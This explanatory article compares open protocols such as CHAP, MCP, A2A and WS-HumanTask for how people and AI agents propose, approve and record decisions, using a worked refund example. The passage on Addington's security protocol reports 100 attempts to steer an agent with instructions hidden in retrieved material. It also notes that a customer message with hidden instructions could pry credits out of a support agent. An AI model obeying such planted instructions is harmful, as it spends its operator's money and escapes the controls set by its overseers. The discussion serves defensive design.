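# Open Protocols for Humans and AI Systems Making Decisions Together

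## What a protocol for shared decisions covers

An open protocol for shared decisions is a published specification of how people and AI agents propose, review, approve and record decisions when they work on the same case. An agent is an AI system that plans and acts over several steps. Similarly, people with email accounts at different companies can write to each other because the companies' programs follow the same public rules for what a message looks like.

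Businesses already let agents draft replies to customers, assess insurance claims and comment on code, while people check some of the output. Most large companies can build the checking steps themselves. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) describes the information that is lost when every team does this in its own code. A reviewer's correction may survive only as the final text, and a person's refusal to decide may look the same as a timeout. The paper proposes CHAP, a draft protocol from the company Brightbeam AI, as a remedy.

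### The refund case

One of the CHAP paper's examples is a refund. The version here follows it closely, but the dollar limits are illustrative because the paper gives none.

A customer writes that an order arrived broken. A supervisor assigns the case to a support agent, which looks up the order history and the customer's records, drafts a reply and proposes a credit of $80. Company rules let the agent grant up to $50 alone, so the case goes to a reviewer, Alice, who may grant up to $100. Alice softens the wording of the reply, raises the credit to $120 and gives "goodwill adjustment" as her reason. Because this exceeds her limit, two more people, Bob and Carol, must approve it. They do, and a second agent issues the credit. Weeks later, an auditor wants to know how the proposed credit of $80 became $120.

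Alice could have settled the case on her own at $80, but by raising the amount she turned her decision into a proposal to Bob and Carol.

### The parts of a decision

A protocol can do a great deal for some parts of a decision and almost nothing for others, so it is useful to consider each part of the refund decision separately.

| Part | In the refund case | What a protocol can fix | What stays outside it |
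|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How should the company make good the broken order? | A task record with an identifier, an owner and the customer's message | Whether this is the right question |
| Options | Refund or replacement; how large a credit | A format for listing choices and for the answers a reviewer may give | Which choices the agent thinks of, and how a screen shows them |
| Evidence | Order history, customer records | References to what the agent consulted | Whether the records are correct, and whether they are enough |
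| Judgment | Alice's view that $80 is too little | Fields for her verdict and her reason | The judgment itself, which comes from a person or a model |
| Authority | $50 for the agent, $100 for Alice, two more people above that | A check that the sender may take this step | The limits, which are company policy |
| Action | The second agent issues $120 | The rule that approval comes before payment | The payment system |
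| Record | The history the auditor reads | What each entry contains, and in what order | How long to keep it, and whether it satisfies a regulator |

Nearly everything in the third column concerns form. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, sorts what protocols specify into four kinds: the format of a request, the order of steps, the limits on who may do what, and how to find out what a tool or another agent can do. Without such rules, a model has to guess at all four each time it acts. Following them does not make a $120 credit a good decision.

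A protocol helps least with judgment. Shahid and colleagues say that CHAP offers no defence against a person who approves a draft without reading it, or against an agent that invents a citation. A protocol can require that the draft reach Alice, but whether she reads it depends on her, her workload and the interface she uses.

A protocol for shared decisions specifies the request and the answer, and companies can build very different screens on top of it. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how agents should contact people, works this way. The agent sends one structured request with a summary, some detail and a list of possible answers. An adapter then turns the request into buttons in a chat program, a formatted email or coloured text in a command line. When Alice clicks a button, the adapter turns her click back into a structured answer.

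### Protocol, platform, policy, workflow engine

These words overlap in ordinary use, and much confusion about what a protocol could do for the refund desk comes from mixing them up.

A protocol is a published set of message formats, permitted steps and obligations that independent programs can follow to work together. For example, it might require an approval with changes to include the changes, the reviewer's name and a reason.

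A platform is a product in which one vendor supplies the agents, approval steps, storage and user interface. An example is a help-desk subscription that includes the drafting agent, Alice's approve button and the case history.

Policy means the deploying organisation's own rules: "the agent may grant up to $50 alone."

A workflow engine is software that runs the steps of a business process in order, waits when necessary, and retries any that fail. If the payment service is down when the $120 is due, the engine tries again ten minutes later.

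The $50 limit is a policy, which is separate from the protocol. A protocol can carry the limit or cite the document that contains it, but a different company will want a different number. Shahid and colleagues give the example of an insurer and a support desk that both use CHAP's signals about risk and cost but can route cases differently.

Workflow engines such as Temporal, Airflow and Argo are a more serious rival to a protocol, because they can already hold a step that amounts to "wait for Alice". According to the CHAP paper, an engine can schedule her step but does not define what her answer means. Two companies could run the same engine and still store her change from $80 to $120 in incompatible ways. CHAP therefore leaves scheduling, queues and retries to the engine and defines only what the human steps mean. This division will be less tidy in a running system, because CHAP and the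 engine each have their own list of task states and somebody has to keep the two in agreement.

### What MCP and A2A connect

Two open protocols for agents are already in wide use. They are meant to save businesses from building custom connections between agents that run on different models and platforms, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools (functions the model can run), resources (data to read) and prompts (templates). A client inside the AI application finds out what the server offers and uses it. In the refund case, the support agent would read the order history through one MCP server, and the second agent would issue the $120 through another. The specification requires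 an application to get the user's explicit consent before it runs any tool. According to the specification, MCP cannot enforce this at the protocol level, so whoever builds the application is responsible for the consent screens.

The Agent2Agent Protocol, or A2A, connects one agent to another. Google launched it in April 2025, and since August 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts, has housed both A2A and MCP. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) summarizes the protocol as four objects. An Agent Card states what an agent can do and how to reach it. A Task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, a Message carries text or data, and an Artifact is what the task produced. The agent being called is opaque, so the caller never sees its tools, memory, model or plan. Suppose the courier that delivered the broken parcel runs its own claims agent. The support agent could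 read that agent's card, send it a task asking whether the courier logged any damage, and follow the task until the answer came back.

A2A's sponsors present it as a convenience that agents can delegate work "without a human brokering the handoff" (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026). That is probably right for a question to a courier, but it doesn't settle who has the standing to commit either company. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the parties have to make additional arrangements before any authority between them has legal effect.

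### Is anything missing?

When the refund is handled through both protocols, the MCP traffic contains a request for an order history and, later, a call to a payment tool with the value 120. The A2A traffic contains a task that the courier's agent completed. Neither includes Alice's change, her reason or the two approvals, unless the company's own programmers add them. Shahid and colleagues refer to this gap when they argue that neither protocol defines the shared workspace in which people and agents do accountable work. By that they mean a common form for approving, changing, declining or passing on a piece of work, and a common history of who did so.

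People appear in both MCP and A2A, as customers and as sources of information. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* explains the two protocols with a car repair shop, where a customer uses A2A to tell the manager agent about a rattling noise. An MCP server can pause a request until a user supplies missing information, a mechanism that Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) reworked in July. AIODP's *Brightbeam AI open-sources CHAP* (2026), a short news notice, says that both protocols leave out the responsible human, which is too strong if it means that people are absent. But neither protocol offers a standard way to represent someone with a $100 limit who disagrees with the agent.

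*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) offers an assessment from outside the CHAP team, which has its own protocol to promote. It scores five agent protocols, including MCP and A2A, on six features, with up to two points for each: membership rules, structured argument, voting, the preservation of dissent, escalation to a human authority, and a log from which someone could replay the decision. MCP and A2A each scored one out of twelve, and none of the five protocols had any provision for escalation to a person. MCP can request user input, but this earned no points for escalation because no rule about risk or confidence sends a decision to someone with authority.

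Kang and Diponegoro's study is good but imperfect evidence. They examined how communities of agents could govern themselves, which is not quite Alice's situation, and they assessed the November 2025 version of MCP. The newer version would hardly score better on their scale. MCP's only point was for audit, partly because its sessions kept track of a connection, and the July 2026 revision removed sessions.

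A harder objection is that the gap may not call for a new protocol. Kang and Diponegoro point out that existing protocols can already carry governance messages as content they do not interpret, and that someone could add the missing steps through A2A's extension mechanism, though nobody had done so when they wrote. CHAP comes with an adapter that presents every CHAP operation as an ordinary MCP tool, so MCP can evidently carry Alice's decision. But there is still no agreement on how to write the decision down, and whether that agreement comes as a separate protocol or as an extension to A2A seems secondary.

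### CHAP's Core

CHAP has a small mandatory part, the Core, and a set of optional profiles. It is a public draft, and its authors expect the profiles to change faster than the Core.

The central object is the workspace, a bounded space with a list of members, the rules in force, the tasks under way and a log. A participant is anyone or anything that can send or receive messages there: a person, an agent, a service, a group, or a "bridge" that stands in for work in another system, such as the courier's agent. Identifiers include a type, as in `human:alice@example.org` or `agent:triage-bot#v3.2`, so a reader of the log can tell a person from a program and one version of an agent from another.

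Messages normally pass through a service called the coordinator. It checks that a message has the right form, that the sender belongs to the workspace and has the authority for this step, and that policy allows it. If the message passes, the coordinator updates the task and appends the message to the evidence log in a single operation. If the coordinator rejects the message, it does neither. Shahid and colleagues treat this coupling as the crucial property, because without it a case could change state with no record of why.

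A task is a unit of work with an owner, a state and a result. An artefact is a stored output of a task, such as the agent's $80 draft or Alice's $120 version. When the agent has used MCP to look up an order, the artefact can cite the lookup with a hash instead of copying the whole exchange. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the content.

Seven operations are enough for all this: describing the workspace, joining it, leaving it, creating a task, updating a task, completing a task, and reading the log. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Notation for the Human-Agent Symphony*, Shahid argues that keeping the number this small makes it possible to test every implementation on all seven.

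"Approve" is not among the seven in CHAP's Core, because human review comes with the profiles. A company could adopt all of Core and still have no standard way to record what Alice did, which is the same gap that the CHAP paper identifies in MCP and A2A.

### The eleven profiles

| Profile | What it adds |
|---|---|
| `review` | Requests for review, and five answers: approve, reject, override, abstain, escalate |
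| `whisper` | A quick question to a person during the work, with a deadline and a default answer |
| `deliberation` | Decisions by several people under a stated rule, such as a quorum or a weighted vote |
| `handoff` | Transfer of unfinished work, for instance between shifts |
| `routing` | Recorded choices of who handles a case and how closely someone reviews it |
| `modes` | Stages of autonomy for a new agent: shadow, trial, production |
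| `control` | Commands to pause, cancel or roll back work |
| `identity-oidc` | A link between a person and a login through the OpenID Connect standard |
| `identity-vc` | A link between a participant and a credential from an outside body |
| `security-signed` | Cryptographic signatures on messages |
| `audit-scitt` | Entries in an external log that third parties can verify |

A workspace announces which optional profiles are active, and participants should not assume the others. Shahid and colleagues' sample log for their refund has fifteen messages, five of them from people. Eight of the fifteen belong to optional profiles: two to `whisper`, two to `review` and four to `deliberation`. They also suggest starter sets of profiles for common uses. The set for support desks includes `review`, `whisper`, `handoff` and `routing` but not `deliberation`, so a desk using it would have no standard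 form for Bob and Carol's joint decision unless it added `deliberation`.

### What CHAP leaves out on purpose

The authors list five things that CHAP deliberately does not define. Three of them matter a good deal for the refund.

CHAP's Core has no taxonomy of claims. It carries the sentence "The parcel was damaged in transit" the same way whether it is a fact from the courier's records or a guess by the support agent. A company that wants to label facts and guesses has to supply its own labels.

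CHAP also does not calibrate confidence. An agent may attach a confidence score to its draft, such as 0.85, but the protocol does not guarantee that the score is comparable across models or that drafts with that score are right 85 percent of the time. The operator has to work out how reliable the scores are.

CHAP also does not cover whether a record satisfies a regulator. AIODP's notice links CHAP to human oversight under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Shahid and colleagues say, more carefully, that CHAP records who decided what, when and on which inputs, and that the organisation and its regulators must decide whether that is enough.

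The other two omissions are a detailed model of time, including the period for which a statement holds, and a vocabulary for relations between artefacts, such as cause and effect.

CHAP stops here because its designers think a protocol that tried to cover all collaborative work would end up bloated, tied to one industry, or both. That seems right, but they acknowledge the drawback that equivalent evidence may mean different things in two CHAP deployments. A company that moved its refund desk from one CHAP system to another could transfer the $80, the $120, Alice's reason and both votes. Its rule that any draft with a confidence below 0.7 goes to a person would move too, but if the new system ran a different model, the rule might select quite different cases.

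## Roles: who proposes, who decides and who answers for it

Companies often say that an AI system has a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes some part in what it does. In the refund case, the phrase fits the supervisor who assigned the work; Alice, who changed the draft; and Bob and Carol, who approved the change. But only Bob and Carol could release the $120, and an auditor who learns only that a human was in the loop can't tell whether it was one of them.

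A role is a set of steps that its holder may or must take. Shared decisions usually involve five roles: a proposer puts forward an option, a reviewer examines it, a decider commits the organisation to it, an executor carries it out, and an accountable owner answers for the result, even in cases she never saw. In the refund case, who holds each role depends on the amount of the refund.

| Role | If Alice approves $80 | When she raises it to $120 |
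|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Support agent | Alice |
| Reviewer | Alice | Bob and Carol |
| Decider | Alice | Bob and Carol, jointly |
| Executor | Second agent | Second agent |
| Accountable owner | Whoever company policy names, perhaps the head of support | The same person |

A role has to be assigned to a person for a specific task, because a staff directory that lists Alice as an "approver" is correct for the $80 but wrong for the $120. Of the five roles, the accountable owner is the easiest to leave out of the record. She may never send a message, so her name won't appear in a message log unless the log has a field for the owner.

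### Levels of automation

An older way to describe divided authority is a single scale. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. They range from a person doing everything to the computer acting alone and deciding whether to tell anyone. At level five, the computer picks an action and carries it out if a person approves. At level six, it acts unless the person stops it in time.

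The $80 refund is at level five because nothing happens until Alice approves it. The $120 refund is also at level five. The scale includes only one human and one machine, so it doesn't show that Alice loses authority between the two amounts. The support agent has no single level, because it acts alone up to $50 and needs approval above that.

Later researchers refined the idea. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a US expert committee, separates understanding the situation, choosing and acting, and each can have its own level. The committee lists managing several AI systems at different levels as an open research problem. A refund desk with two agents already has this problem on a small scale.

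Some critics think the scales are useless because they fix the division of work in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Defenders reply that levels can change over time and that the scales give "semi-autonomous" an exact meaning. The defenders seem right, but a level doesn't identify who answers for the outcome.

One advantage of the scales over a list of roles is that they help predict what happens to a person's attention. In research that the National Academies reviewed, people were least aware of the situation when automation handled a whole function, from gathering data to acting, and they coped worst when that automation failed. A company's chart of roles looks the same whether Alice reviews ten drafts a day or a thousand.

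Someone must also have the authority to change the level. The review distinguishes adaptive automation, where the system sets its own level, from adaptable automation, where the operator sets it. The few studies that compare them generally favour letting the operator set the level, although a busy operator may not have time to do so. At the refund desk, this means deciding who may raise the agent's limit from $50 to $75.

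### Who may not approve

Designers of business software had to settle these questions long before language models existed. OASIS's *Web Services* (2010) specifies WS-HumanTask, a standard way for automated processes to give work to people. In one example, a mortgage process creates an approval task when the amount exceeds a threshold. The task appears on the task lists of several approvers, and one of them claims it, checks the data, and approves or rejects the mortgage. These steps are hidden from the process, which receives only the answer.

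The approvers who may claim the task are its potential owners. Whoever claims it becomes the actual owner, does the work and completes it. A designer can name the potential owners in advance but must not name the actual owner, because that role depends on what people do once the task exists.

Every running task must also have at least one stakeholder and at least one business administrator. The stakeholder is responsible for the task's oversight and outcome, and comes closest to being its accountable owner. A business administrator has the same powers as a stakeholder, but over all tasks of that type. Only a business administrator may replace the people in a role while the task is running.

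An excluded owner is someone who may not take the task. WS-HumanTask can use this role to stop people from approving their own proposals, a safeguard known as the four-eyes principle. Suppose that raising the credit to $120 creates a second approval task, open to Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan, and the designer has written a rule that excludes whoever made the proposal. The software removes Alice, who made it, from the group, and the task appears only on the other three people's lists. OASIS requires every implementation to supply a function called `except` for this, which returns the users who are in one set but not in another.

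Exclusion also overrides other roles. A person with several roles on a task may normally do whatever any one of them allows, but someone on the excluded list must not perform any operation on the task or its subtasks.

Vendors use much the same terms. Informatica's *User roles for Human Tasks* lists potential owners, excluded owners and administrators, and SAP's *Defining Excluded Owners* gives the example of a purchase order, where the requester is not allowed to process its approval.

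Software does not always enforce this rule. The software company Progress documents that, in its own product, an excluded person can still complete the task if a colleague delegates it to them. A bug report at Red Hat describes a simple four-eyes process in which the same user could claim and complete both tasks. WS-HumanTask has no built-in concept of a proposer, so the rule applies only if the designer remembers to write the exclusion.

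Agents create another gap because the `except` function compares user identifiers. If Alice's personal assistant agent submits the $120 proposal under its own identifier, the software excludes the assistant but lets Alice approve what is really her own proposal. To prevent this, the system needs a record of whom the agent was acting for.

### Humans, agents and tools

Okutomi (2026) addresses this problem in *An Agent-Human Interaction Overlay for Task Protocols*, which adds rules on top of protocols such as A2A and defines no message format of its own. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Okutomi calls it "intentionally incomplete". It dates from August 2026 and expires in February 2027.

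The draft sorts everything that can take part in a task into three classes. A human is a natural person who can accept responsibility. An agent is an automated entity that can accept responsibility, carry out actions, or act for a human once the system has verified its authority. A tool is a function or resource that others call. A language model may be a tool or part of an agent, but it is not a class of its own.

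In the draft, a participant is a human or an agent in a role that carries responsibility. This is narrower than in CHAP, where services, groups and bridges are also participants. The actor is the authenticated sender of a message. An assignment is the continuing link between a participant and a task. The participant can accept, decline or fulfil it, or be released from it.

A tool cannot accept an assignment because an assignment continues after any single call has ended. When the second agent calls the payment service with the value 120, the service returns a result and has no further part in the case. If the payment bounces a day later, the agent has to notice and try again, because it holds the assignment. For the same reason, a successful payment does not automatically fulfil the assignment. If the company gave the payment service a continuing duty to chase failed credits, the service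 would count as an agent under the draft.

All this only tracks who has to finish the work. An agent that "accepts responsibility" in this sense cannot pay damages or lose its job, and the draft does not require a chain of assignments to end with a person. Delegation does at least leave the original assignment open, so a participant cannot get rid of a task by passing it down.

### When an agent speaks for Alice

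Suppose Alice is on a train and tells her assistant agent to raise the credit to $120 as a goodwill adjustment. The agent sends the message. A log with a single "sender" field can name Alice, who made the judgment, or the agent, which wrote the message, but not both.

Under Okutomi's rules, the receiving system records both the participant and the actor, using sources it trusts instead of the message itself. The participant comes from a registry, which must list Alice as a human with active status. The actor comes from the agent's verified credentials. The receiver then ties the two identities, and every field that matters to the decision, to a hash of the request. If someone changes $120 to $150 in transit, the hash no longer matches. The receiver also checks that the authorisation is still valid, that the message is not a replay, and that the stored case has not changed in the meantime.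 It rejects the request if any check fails.

Then the train enters a tunnel, and the agent gets no confirmation that its message arrived. Before resending, it must open a new session and ask whether the system stored the first message. If it has to retry, it reuses the same event identifier so that Alice's judgment is not recorded twice.

None of these checks would catch a mishearing, such as the agent hearing "a hundred and twenty" when Alice said "a hundred and two". Alice can send a correction that points back to the earlier response, and the history keeps both, but the correction doesn't reverse a payment that has already gone out.

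The pair of names would also close the gap in the four-eyes rule. `except` compares user identifiers, but an exclusion that compared participants would match Alice to her assistant's proposal and stop her from approving it.

In August 2026, public code for the draft already handled assignments, response history, and the binding of requests to identities. It did not yet distinguish humans, agents and tools, and it still counted an automated service as a kind of participant. It also could not yet look up the result of a message after a lost reply, which the agent in the tunnel needs to do.

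### A responsibility matrix for loans

Two research prototypes go further than definitions, in that their developers assigned the roles and then ran cases through them.

Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta (2025), in *HADA*, built a set of agents around a program that decides on short-term bank loans. The program is a decision tree, which they trained on 614 anonymised applications from a public dataset. Each stakeholder has a dedicated agent to talk to, and a controller agent passes requests to the right one. The roles come from a RACI matrix, a common management chart. For each activity it names who is responsible (does the work), who is accountable (answers for it), whom to consult and whom to inform. These are four of its eight rows:

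| Activity | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on one loan | Business manager | HADA | Customer | Nobody |
| Approving a new version of the program | Business manager | Business manager | Data scientist, HADA | Chief credit officer, audit manager, ethics manager |
| Auditing one loan decision | Audit manager | Audit manager | Data scientist, HADA | Chief credit officer, business manager, customer, ethics manager |
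| Handling an ethics concern | Ethics manager | Ethics manager | Data scientist, HADA | Chief credit officer, business manager, audit manager |

The matrix at least makes it explicit that software does the work on each loan and that a manager who may never see the application answers for that work.

The main test was a scripted story. The business manager changes the program's goal from winning new customers to reducing credit losses. A data scientist finds that adding the applicant's ZIP code helps, and asks HADA to stress this gain in the approval request to speed up the sign-off. HADA offers the business manager immediate deployment or further checks, and the manager chooses to deploy immediately. Later a borrower notices the ZIP code in the paperwork and complains that it can stand in for income or ethnicity. HADA finds that the bank's list of sensitive attributes doesn't include ZIP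 codes and opens a ticket. The ethics manager then has the attribute flagged and removed from the program.

The matrix worked well once there was a complaint, because someone was responsible for it, but it did little before then. The right person approved the new version based on a message that the proposer had helped to shape, while the ethics manager only had to be informed. Even a perfect record of roles would have shown the approval as valid, although the change was bad.

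Besides the role-plays, the developers ran 36 simulated dialogues in which six software agents stood in for the stakeholders. They report that the prototype met all six of their design objectives, but acknowledge that scripted scenarios and a single dataset limit what they can conclude. Their work is good evidence that software can store a responsibility matrix and use it to route requests. It doesn't show whether a real manager who answers for thousands of automated loans would supervise them any better with this software.

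### Proposing, authorising and executing

In *From Playbooks to Decisions*, Addington divides the work more strictly, and only among machines. The Cyber Agent Coordination Protocol (CACP) is for computer security, where agents may have to cut off an infected machine within seconds. A Hunter agent looks for signs of attack and proposes a response, with a pointer to the evidence. A Policy agent checks the proposal against the organisation's rules of engagement and, if it complies, issues a signed grant. A Responder agent acts only with a valid grant for that particular proposal.

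The Policy agent contains a language model, but the model may only suggest how to interpret a rule. A conventional rule engine, which always gives the same answer to the same input, makes the decision. This is a sensible precaution because a rule engine, unlike a language model, can't be persuaded by malicious text.

Each completed cycle produces a Decision Card. In the published sample, the Hunter flags a possible intruder moving between machines, the Policy agent cites rule ROE-SEC-04 and a risk score of 0.87, and the Responder isolates the machine and reports that it is in quarantine. The card names a proposer, an authoriser and an executor, but no person. An auditor would need another document to find out who wrote ROE-SEC-04.

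Addington tested the protocol on 50 simulated attacks with two analysts. The analysts found the evidence and the rule behind an action in 4.9 seconds on average with Decision Cards, compared with 8.6 seconds with ordinary chat-style logs. The cards also did better than logs that had the same fields without signatures or enforced steps, but the paper gives no figure for that comparison. That comparison is more interesting because the fields alone might account for most of the gain.

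Addington also made 100 attempts to mislead the Hunter with instructions hidden in the material it retrieved. No action outside the rules went through. The design comes close to guaranteeing this result, because the Responder rejects any action without a matching grant. The coordination added 22 milliseconds to each decision, compared with 1.2 seconds for the language model.

A misled Hunter can still propose something harmful that the rules permit, such as isolating a healthy machine. The refund desk has the same weakness, since a customer's message with hidden instructions might well get $50 out of the support agent, though perhaps not $500. Addington says that the protocol does not guarantee correct policy judgment, and that the case of a compromised Policy agent still needs testing.

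### Tying a role to a login

All of these designs assume that the system can identify each participant. Identity binding connects a name in the protocol, such as `human:alice@example.org`, to proof of identity from outside the protocol. WS-HumanTask leaves the method open. CHAP has two optional profiles for identity binding, which prove different things.

One profile uses OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. Alice logs in with her employer's login service, which issues a signed token containing her identity. The CHAP coordinator can then check the signature and match the token to her entry in the workspace. The other profile uses verifiable credentials, which are digital statements signed by an outside issuer. For example, an insurance regulator could issue one to certify that Alice is a licensed claims adjuster.

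Neither of them contains Alice's $100 limit. Shahid and colleagues point out that an identity provider can authenticate a participant but does not define how that participant approves, rejects or escalates. The system has to look up the limit separately for each decision. If Alice changes jobs on Monday and the directory still lists her old role on Tuesday, her login will work and the system will accept her approval.

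A login also doesn't prove that Alice was at the keyboard. If her assistant agent works inside her open browser session, the system attributes the agent's actions to her, so distinguishing the participant from the actor requires giving the agent its own credentials. A person with two accounts can satisfy a four-eyes rule alone. A signature shows only that someone used a particular key, so a Hunter agent manipulated by hidden instructions still signs its proposals validly.

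### Should agents be able to search for people?

The two proposals for connecting agents with people disagree about how an agent should find someone with the right role.

Liang and colleagues propose a registry that AI agents can search for people to help them. Each person has a Human Card with an identifier, a job title, expertise tags, contact addresses and a current status such as "available" or "busy". An agent in difficulty searches for an available person with a particular tag, much as it would look up a software tool. They call this treating the human as a node in the system, and contrast it with today's practice, in which people start an agent's work and then remain outside it.

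The demonstration is a simulated fault in an online shop's checkout service. The agent searches for someone available with the tag "kubernetes", the name of the software that runs the service, and finds a senior engineer. It asks him which of two configuration files to change, and later asks him to approve a restart. This is faster than posting in a general channel and waiting for a reply. But the agent searched only for expertise, then treated the engineer as having the authority to approve the restart. His card also happened to include "approver", a tag the agent had not searched for. He had also helped choose the change that the restart was for, so nobody independent reviewed it.

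Okutomi excludes people from agent search. Finding a person is a separate process that the person must opt into, and each consent covers one requester, one purpose, one capability, one channel and a limited period. A search returns a temporary candidate identifier, without a name or address. The identifier is different for each requester, so two companies can't compare results to learn that they found the same person. If the person agrees to be contacted, the requester gets a link to a relay that passes messages on. The person can withdraw consent later.

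The disagreement is partly about which mistake is worse. Liang and colleagues worry about an agent being stuck while the right expert sits idle, whereas Okutomi worries about people's skills, availability and working relationships becoming visible to any program that queries them. Inside one company, the first worry is more serious, because the employer already has a staff directory and a rota, and employees are seldom very free to refuse to appear in them. Between companies, Okutomi has the better case. If the courier's claims agent could search the retailer's staff for people who approve payments, a fraudster's agent could too, and Liang and colleagues describe no consent step and no limit on who may search. However, Okutomi's version is much slower, and its public code doesn't include a working relay or protection against abuse.

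Most workplace decisions may not need either. In WS-HumanTask, a process that needs an approval creates a task for a role, such as "refund approvers above $100", and the task software looks up who holds that role today in the company's directory. If the lookup finds nobody, the business administrator has to nominate someone. A support agent could work the same way, with no information about Bob or Carol until one of them answers.

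## How an agent asks a person to decide

When the support agent proposes a credit of $80, the software has to pause and get an answer from Alice. She may reply in ten seconds, or much later if she is at lunch. The software's designers have to decide what happens to the half-finished payment while it waits and how it resumes once she replies.

Published protocols differ in how an agent asks a person to decide. Under MCP, the payment call ends, and the application makes it again with Alice's answer attached. Under A2A, the task stays open in a waiting state. Twilio's A2H adds a separate service that carries the question to Alice's phone and brings back a signed reply. In each example below, the agent asks Alice whether the company may credit $80 for order 7719. The details are illustrative.

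### MCP: the call comes back unfinished

A billing tool that needs confirmation before it issues a refund is one of the examples in Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP*. Say the payment service is an MCP server with a tool called `issue_credit`, and the help-desk application calls it with the value 80. The service's rules require a person's approval for that amount, so the server returns this instead of a receipt:

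```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "approve_credit": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Credit $80 for order 7719?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "approved": { "type": "boolean" } },
          "required": ["approved"]
        }
      }
    }
  },
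  "requestState": "opaque-text-from-the-server"
}
```

MCP's word for such a question is an elicitation. The last field, `requestState`, holds whatever the server will need to pick up the work later, and the application must not read or change it. The application shows Alice the question and puts her answer in this form:

```json
{
  "approve_credit": {
    "action": "accept",
    "content": { "approved": true }
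  }
}
```

It then resends the original call with the same amount and order number, adding her answer and the unchanged `requestState`. The second call is independent of the first and has its own request number under *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that defines this exchange. The server checks the answer, pays the $80 and returns an ordinary result.

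Before the version of 28 July 2026, a server could ask its question while the original call was still open, by sending a request to the application. This was awkward for a large service, which runs many copies of the same server and spreads the calls among them. Either Alice's answer had to get back to the copy that had asked, which had to keep running with the call half finished, or all the copies had to share a store of unfinished calls. The project's guide for Python programmers, Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, summarizes the change as "Return, don't call back". The second call now contains what the server needs, so any copy can take it.

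Under the old design, some services could hardly ask their users anything. One example is the database company Supabase, whose MCP server keeps no memory between calls. With the new design, its tools can check with a user before they create a project that costs money or run a query that would delete data, according to Supabase's Inian Parameshwaran, who is quoted in the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

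Körbächer (2026) warns in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, a guide from the foundation that hosts MCP, that existing code is often written like a script with a pause in the middle. In the new design, the code ends and later restarts from the top, so it has to determine how far it had got. Programmers whose code relies on a pause must restructure it, which Körbächer calls the real work of moving to the new version.

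In the new version, a server may also ask the user questions only while it is handling a call from the application, which was previously just a recommendation. This means Alice is "never prompted out of nowhere" (Model Context Protocol, 2026, post on the release candidate). But if the payment service detects two days later that the credit went to the wrong card, it can't use an elicitation to ask her what to do until an application calls it again.

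### Accept, decline, cancel

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines three actions that an elicitation can return. `accept` means the person submitted the form. `decline` means she explicitly refused. `cancel` means she made no choice, for instance because she closed the window or pressed Escape, or because her browser failed to load the page.

The distinction between `decline` and `cancel` is useful because a server that treated `cancel` as `decline` would record a refusal that Alice never made. `accept` is easier to misread. In the example above, she could leave the box unticked and press Submit, which would return `accept` with `approved` set to false. A server that checked only the action would pay the $80 anyway. The action describes only what happened to the form, so the server must also read the form's contents to find out whether she approved the refund.

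The specification lets a server ask again after a refusal and sets no limit on how many times it can return `input_required`. Körbächer advises programmers to count the rounds and give up at some limit.

The example uses form mode, in which the application displays a simple form and can read the answers. A form may contain text, numbers, yes-or-no boxes and lists of choices, but no nested structure. Alice could use one to change 80 to 120 or retype the reply to the customer, but forms have no standard way to show her which words the agent changed since the last draft. A field can have a default value, which the application should fill in beforehand, but Alice still has to submit the form.

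URL mode sends the person to a web page instead, so that what she types there never passes through the application or the language model. Servers must use it for passwords, payment credentials and similar secrets. The application has to show her the full address and get her consent before opening it. An `accept` means only that she agreed to open the page. The server finds out separately what she did there, and must check that the person on the page is the one whose call started the exchange.

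*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025), an earlier draft proposal that has since expired, also tried to keep people's information from agents. In its protocol, people confirm an agent's proposed actions and supply the information a tool needs without disclosing it to the agent.

Simply approving a credit doesn't involve secret information, so the specification permits form mode for it. URL mode still seems better for larger sums, because Alice would confirm on a page that the payment service controls, and the service would check her login itself.

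Neither mode has a field that names the person to ask. The question goes to the application and reaches whoever is using it. This works well if Alice has the help desk open. If the agent runs overnight with nobody at the screen, or if the decision belongs to Bob and Carol, the company has to build its own way to deliver the question. An application may also be unable to show elicitations. The server must not send any in that case, and Körbächer recommends a clean refusal over an unsafe fallback.

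MCP's way of asking will probably spread anyway. Its main software kits get nearly half a billion downloads a month, and Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to the programs people use them from, has based its elicitation on MCP's.

### A2A: the task waits

Suppose instead that a separate payment agent issues credits, and the support agent sends it the job as an A2A task. The payment agent needs approval, so it changes the task's state and attaches a question. Leaving out some routine fields, the task now looks like this:

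```json
{
  "id": "task-7719",
  "status": {
    "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
    "message": {
      "parts": [{ "text": "Credit $80 for order 7719?" }]
    }
  }
}
```

The support agent gets an answer and sends it with the `SendMessage` method, including the task's identifier. The payment agent sets the task back to `TASK_STATE_WORKING`, pays, and marks it completed. The task keeps its identifier, so anyone following it can see that it stopped for input and then resumed.

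Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page for A2A tasks describes `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` as an interrupted state rather than a terminal one such as completed, failed or rejected. The agent that needs input sends its question to the calling agent, which may already have the answer, ask Alice, or make something up. The reply can be a sentence or structured data, but A2A has no standard fields for recording who approved what. If the support agent sends "Approved", the payment agent has no other evidence that Alice approved anything.

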